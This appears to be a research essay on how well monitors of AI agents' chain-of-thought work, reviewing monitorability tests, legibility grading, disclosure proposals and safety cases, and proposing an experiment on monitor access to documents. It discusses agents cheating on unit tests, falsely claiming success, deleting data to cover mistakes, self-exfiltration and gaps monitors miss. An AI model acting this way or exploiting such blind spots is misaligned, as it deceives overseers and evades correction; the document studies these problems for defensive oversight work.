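Having a monitor look things up takes time, costs money and sacrifices some privacy, so a developer needs to know how much its monitor misses without looking things up. AI companies already publish scores for how well a monitor can follow their models. If a monitor lacks the runbook, these scores might fall and alert the developer, or they might stay high, depending on the test cases and what the monitor reads during the tests.

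### OpenAI's three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations, in three groups, of monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour.

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, for example by adding a note that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model then picks D more often, the monitor has to recognise the note's influence.
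- Process tests use problems that have only a few possible solutions. For a question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, experts listed three valid routes. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of these routes in what it reads.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks in which the result shows whether the agent misbehaved. If an agent passes every unit test on a programming task that nobody can solve honestly, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

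The score, g-mean², is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases that it passes. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan and colleagues chose it over F1 because F1 changes with how common the misbehaviour is, so it is hard to use for comparing models that misbehave at different rates.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the note caused. Suppose a model picks D in 25% of runs without the note and 85% of runs with it. The note accounts for at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of the D answers given with it. The thyroid study used the same lower bound. A monitor that attributes at least 71% of these answers to the note scores 1 on this part of the test, and one that attributes only 60% scores 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85. If the second monitor also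 correctly passes 90% of the runs without the note, and 90% of the runs in which the model saw the note but chose another answer, its overall score is 0.85 × √(0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.77.

### What the monitor reads

Guan and colleagues ran their monitors with three kinds of access.

| Version | The monitor reads | The monitor does not read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoT-only | The agent's reasoning | Tool calls, tool results and the final answer |
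| Action-only | Tool calls, tool results and the final answer | The agent's reasoning |
| All-messages | Everything in the session | Anything outside the session |

Elsewhere in the paper, however, Guan and colleagues say that the action-only monitor sees tool calls and final answers, but don't mention tool results. They also withhold part of the prompt from every monitor in one test, where they instruct an agent working on a copy of OpenAI's code to do a harmful side task. The monitors don't see that instruction because it would reveal the answer.

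CoT-only monitors did much better than action-only monitors, and all-messages monitors did best. This fits the results of the reward-hacking experiments, because most of these tests also measure whether a monitor can detect something the agent knows and may write down, such as a plan to cheat.

The order could be different for mistakes about a document. The table shows whether a good monitor could catch three problems with db-7, assuming the action-only monitor gets tool results.

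| What went wrong | CoT-only | Action-only | All-messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes db-7 to cover up an earlier mistake, and writes this in its reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent overlooks "once billing has moved" in the runbook entry | No | Yes | Yes |
| The runbook is out of date | No | No | No |

A CoT-only monitor therefore hasn't read the cited material. If OpenAI's tests contained many misread documents, its score would drop well below the action-only monitor's. The score, g-mean², is suitable for detecting this. It is the product of two shares whose average is balanced accuracy, so it can't exceed the square of balanced accuracy. When Xu's bound limits balanced accuracy to 50%, g-mean² is at most 0.25. However, the tests lack cases in which an honest agent acts on a false premise.

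The closest test to such a case is Flaky-tools, in which the agent can't do the task because an image is missing or every tool call fails. The agent misbehaves if it claims success or doesn't admit the problem. This was the only outcome-property test in which Guan and colleagues found bad behaviour that monitors had truly missed. They think the agent could lie about finishing without reasoning about it, so its reasoning contained no warning. That is plausible, but a monitor that sees only the reasoning also can't see that the tools failed unless the agent mentions it. An overall score for the test doesn't separate these two causes of missed misbehaviour.

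The gap between CoT-only and all-messages scores is only a partial signal of missing context, because the all-messages monitor gains the tool calls, the tool results and the final answer together. No version of the monitor gets the reasoning and tool calls without the results, and none can open a file or query a database.

"CoT-only" also means different things in different sources. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the monitor gets "task-specific context" as well as the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, whose CoT-only monitor also gets the inputs. If the runbook page were pasted into the prompt, that monitor would have it. If the agent opened the page with a tool, the monitor would have it only if tool results counted as inputs. Two companies could therefore publish CoT-only scores for monitors that were given quite different material.

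### Knowledge that the agent and monitor share

OpenAI released most of the tests in April 2026. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tests measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. For example, an agent doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then incomplete, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

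The argument holds for arithmetic, and for the muon question because both models know the physics, but not for the runbook, which the agent has read and the monitor hasn't. Guan and colleagues describe two ways reasoning can fail a monitor. The relevant information may be missing, which they call a failure of faithfulness, or it may be present but the monitor can't understand it, which they call a failure of legibility. An honest, readable sentence about a runbook the monitor hasn't read doesn't clearly fit either category.

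One of OpenAI's remedies could help here, though OpenAI tested it for another purpose. OpenAI asked agents follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the reasoning that the agent wrote before replying. This made monitors more accurate, especially when the agent had originally reasoned only briefly. Giving monitors only the replies helped less. The agent still had its earlier material in context, so a developer could instead ask it to quote the runbook entry. Like a quotation given before the agent acts, the answer might show that the agent misread the entry, but not that the page was outdated.

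### Weak points in the tests themselves

Outcome-property tests depend on knowing for certain whether an agent misbehaved. Some of OpenAI's impossible programming tasks require an extremely short solution. If a strong model finds an honest solution that short, the test counts it as cheating and penalises any monitor that correctly passes it. Another agent might assume an absurdly low limit is a typo, increase it in the test file and explain why. Whether to label that as cheating depends on what the user would have allowed, which unit tests can't determine.

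Guan and colleagues had a related problem with the harmful side tasks. Their monitors often flagged agents that tried the side task and failed, and these flags counted as false alarms under the original labels. The researchers removed some of the ambiguous cases as a short-term fix.

In intervention tests, the researchers run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and a change that does nothing will often seem to have a small effect by chance. In the April release, they use 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect, and score the monitor on the other 40%. The new method showed that an apparent drop in one test during a model's training had been noise. But it doesn't make models easier to compare, because each model is scored on the questions where the change affected it, and these may differ between models.

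Other developers can run only part of the set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the public tests to compare a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash, and finds that the two score similarly on the process tasks and on one test with encoded hints. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports no results for outcome properties, because the model didn't misbehave on the one public dataset of that kind. When this happens, a developer has scores only for hints and theorems, which are further from what a monitor does in practice.

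### Legibility and coverage

For Google DeepMind's October 2025 measure, Emmons and colleagues have a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage. The grader receives the task, the reasoning and the final answer. The measure doesn't test whether a monitor can detect anything. They use difficult problems, where the model being graded probably needs written reasoning, and grade reasoning only when the final answer is correct, so that a confused model's poor reasoning doesn't affect the result.

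The examples use a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a hypotenuse of 5. Reasoning that consists only of "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps before the square root. A full derivation gets 4 for both, even if the model then goes on to discuss an imaginary "Newton's law of triangles", as long as the final answer is 5.

Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text lowered its legibility score, and deleting steps lowered its coverage score. They then graded five models, all of which averaged above 95% of the maximum on both scales.

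Now take an agent that a company has asked to free up storage, with this reasoning:

> The runbook covers four databases. It marks db-3, db-5 and db-6 as in use, and db-7 as retired since March. It allows agents to delete retired databases without a signature. Deleting db-7 would free 400 GB, which is more than the task requires. I'll delete db-7 and leave the other three.

This example should score 4 on both scales because it is in plain English and includes every step from the aim to the deletion. The scores would stay the same if db-7 and db-5 were swapped throughout the reasoning and the final command. The two versions contradict each other about which database is retired, and the grader has no information showing which is right.

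The grader might give a lower score if the reasoning left out the premise. Emmons and colleagues report that it marked down a model for claiming to remember steps from textbooks without explaining them. "The runbook says this is fine" could lose marks for the same reason. The longer version wouldn't, because it explains everything else, even though it doesn't show whether the runbook really contains that statement.

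The measure grades reasoning only when the answer is correct, which makes the problem harder to see. If the developer checks only how much storage the agent freed, deleting db-7 counts as correct and the reasoning receives the top score. If the developer knows that billing needed db-7, the run counts as a failure and the measure excludes it. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as an early warning that reasoning is becoming unreadable or incomplete, and the scores are useful for that.

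### Five conditions for disclosure

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that leading AI developers regularly report a small set of measures. They list five conditions for monitoring to work. To choose what developers should disclose for each condition, they scored 21 candidates on qualities such as how informative they are and how easily an outsider could verify them.

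| Condition | What the developer would disclose | Would it register a monitor without the runbook? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks | Raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture, to qualified outsiders | No |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | No |
| It is faithful | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | No |
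| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses, and important differences between the tested monitor and the one in use | Yes, if the tests include such cases or the developer reports the difference in access |
| The reasoning adds something to the actions | Detection with the actions only, the reasoning only, and the full context | Partly |

The first disclosure would give outsiders the raw reasoning but not necessarily the files it refers to. An outside expert who reads about the retired db-7 would have the same problem as the monitor. The faithfulness tests check, for instance, whether a model admits that a hint influenced it, or whether rewording its reasoning makes it perform worse. An agent that honestly reports what it thinks the runbook says can pass them all.

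The fourth condition is the most promising. Suppose a company tests a monitor that reads full sessions but deploys a cheaper one that never sees tool results. Davies and Bearman's wording would require the company to report the difference if it is material. The wording wouldn't help if neither monitor saw tool results, because there would be no difference to report. A simple addition would be to have developers list exactly what each monitor reads, in tests and in use.

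The fifth could mislead if the test includes many cases where an agent overlooks a condition in the runbook. A monitor with the tool results can catch that mistake whether or not it also reads the reasoning, so the reasoning would seem to add little. Davies and Bearman write that developers should then reconsider how much effort to spend on preserving it. But the result would come from the choice of cases, and the same reasoning might still be the best evidence of a plan to cheat.

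The fifth disclosure is also the only one that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all make in full, according to Davies and Bearman's audit. All three make the other four only in part, and their methods differ too much to compare directly.

Davies and Bearman don't claim that their conditions are exhaustive, but they write that every failure they found in the research literature violates at least one of them. The failures they list include weak monitors, monitors that collude with the agent, and monitors that the agent's reasoning wrongly convinces that an action is permitted. They don't list monitors that lack the file they would need to disagree with the agent. That failure would fall under the fourth condition, where it would look like a weak monitor, and a developer might respond by paying for a more capable model instead of giving the monitor the file.

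The term "full context" can also mislead. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report that Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* links the decline to the model's reasoning, which is less likely to contain incriminating information. These tests detect that kind of decline, but they don't reveal that billing writes to db-7 every night, because that fact isn't in the session.

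### What a safety case takes for granted

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer might write a safety case, which sets out the evidence and reasoning that the model won't cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines one with two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't do a particular dangerous thing without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch the reasoning that makes it possible. The reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful, as long as the model can't work out how to do harm without the monitor noticing.

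Schulz examines at length how reasoning could become unreadable, through private languages, hidden codes or architectures that don't use text. He assumes that a monitor can recognise dangerous reasoning if it is readable, and leaves the evidence for this to other work on safety cases.

His example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. Some reasoning about this would be obvious to any reader, but an agent might also write, "I'll copy the model files to host 14, the backup server listed in the runbook." This is routine maintenance if host 14 is the company's backup server, but self-exfiltration if it belongs to somebody else. Even after reading all of the reasoning, the monitor would need the runbook or a list of the company's servers to tell which it is.

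The roadmap could still work despite this, but the second part of the argument has to specify what the monitor can look up. One technique Schulz discusses could make that easier. A model can split a task into smaller ones and pass each to a separate copy of itself, along with only the material that copy needs. The developer then knows what each copy was given and could give the monitor the same material.

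Schulz's safety case also isn't designed for honest accidents such as the deletion of db-7, where the agent has no dangerous thought for a monitor to find. Schulz notes that any route to catastrophe without monitorable reasoning needs its own safety case. Accidents like this one also need a separate one, even though a monitor can read the agent's reasoning.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have shown the same agent sessions to monitors at each of the four levels of access in the db-7 example and scored their judgements of intent, facts and permission separately. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* comes closest. It found that monitors with less information often did better, but it scored only whether they detected sabotage, in sessions of 1,000 to 40,000 tokens. The benchmarks that let judges open files compare access with no access, and don't score the three judgements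 separately either.

The experiment could start with a few hundred tasks in which an agent has to consult a document before it acts. The researchers would prepare correct and outdated versions of each document, as well as versions with a condition that's easy to overlook. They would also vary the user's request, so that some actions are permitted and others aren't, and include agents instructed to misbehave. The agents would then work normally. Because the researchers set up the environment, they would know whether each premise was true without relying on the agent's reasoning.

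Each session needs separate labels for the three questions, because an agent can mean well, be wrong about the facts and still have permission, as when a user relying on an outdated runbook tells it to delete db-7. The label for facts should record both whether the document supports the agent's claim and whether the claim is true. A monitor that sees tool results can check the first, but may need access to the environment to check the second.

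Every monitor should get the user's request and the same instructions about what to compare. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether a monitor failed because it lacked access or because it lacked guidance, and guidance made a large difference in Xu's experiment. They should pause each session just before the agent's decisive action and save a copy of the environment, so the monitor with full access can still query db-7.

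To test the effect of length, researchers could insert harmless work after the agent reads the document and before it acts, making sessions of perhaps 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. The facts of each case would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would come from the length. With 200 good and 200 bad sessions for each question and length, the margin of error for a balanced accuracy near 50% would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect the larger differences in the table.

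| View | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The reasoning is enough | All three scores are nearly as high with the reasoning alone as with full access |
| Missing files hide mistakes but not intentions | The score for intent hardly changes, while the score for facts starts near 50% and rises with tool results |
| The full session is enough | Access to the environment adds little once the monitor has the tool results, even when documents are out of date |
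| Raw tool results do more harm than good | The scores for intent or permission fall when the monitor gets them |
| Monitors can't use what they get in long sessions | Tool results raise the score for facts in short sessions but not in long ones |

The first result would be surprising but possible. It would mean that agents write differently when they've misread something, perhaps with more hesitation, and that monitors can detect this. The third result is very unlikely if the documents are outdated in ways that leave no trace in the session. If it happened, the researchers should check whether the monitor had failed to look.

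A single overall score would hide most of this. Suppose adding tool results raises the monitor's score for facts from 50% to 80%, but lowers its score for intent from 90% to 85% and for permission from 75% to 60%. The average rises from about 72% to 75%, so a developer who saw only the average would see a small benefit and miss the losses on intent and permission. The developer might do better with a separate monitor for each of the three.

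A company that already stores full sessions could use them to run much of this experiment. One monitor would see the sessions without tool results, and another would see them without tool results or tool calls. The company would have to label the sessions by hand, and real mistakes of this kind may be rare. The fourth level of access would be harder to add afterwards, because few companies keep a copy of every system as it was when an agent acted.
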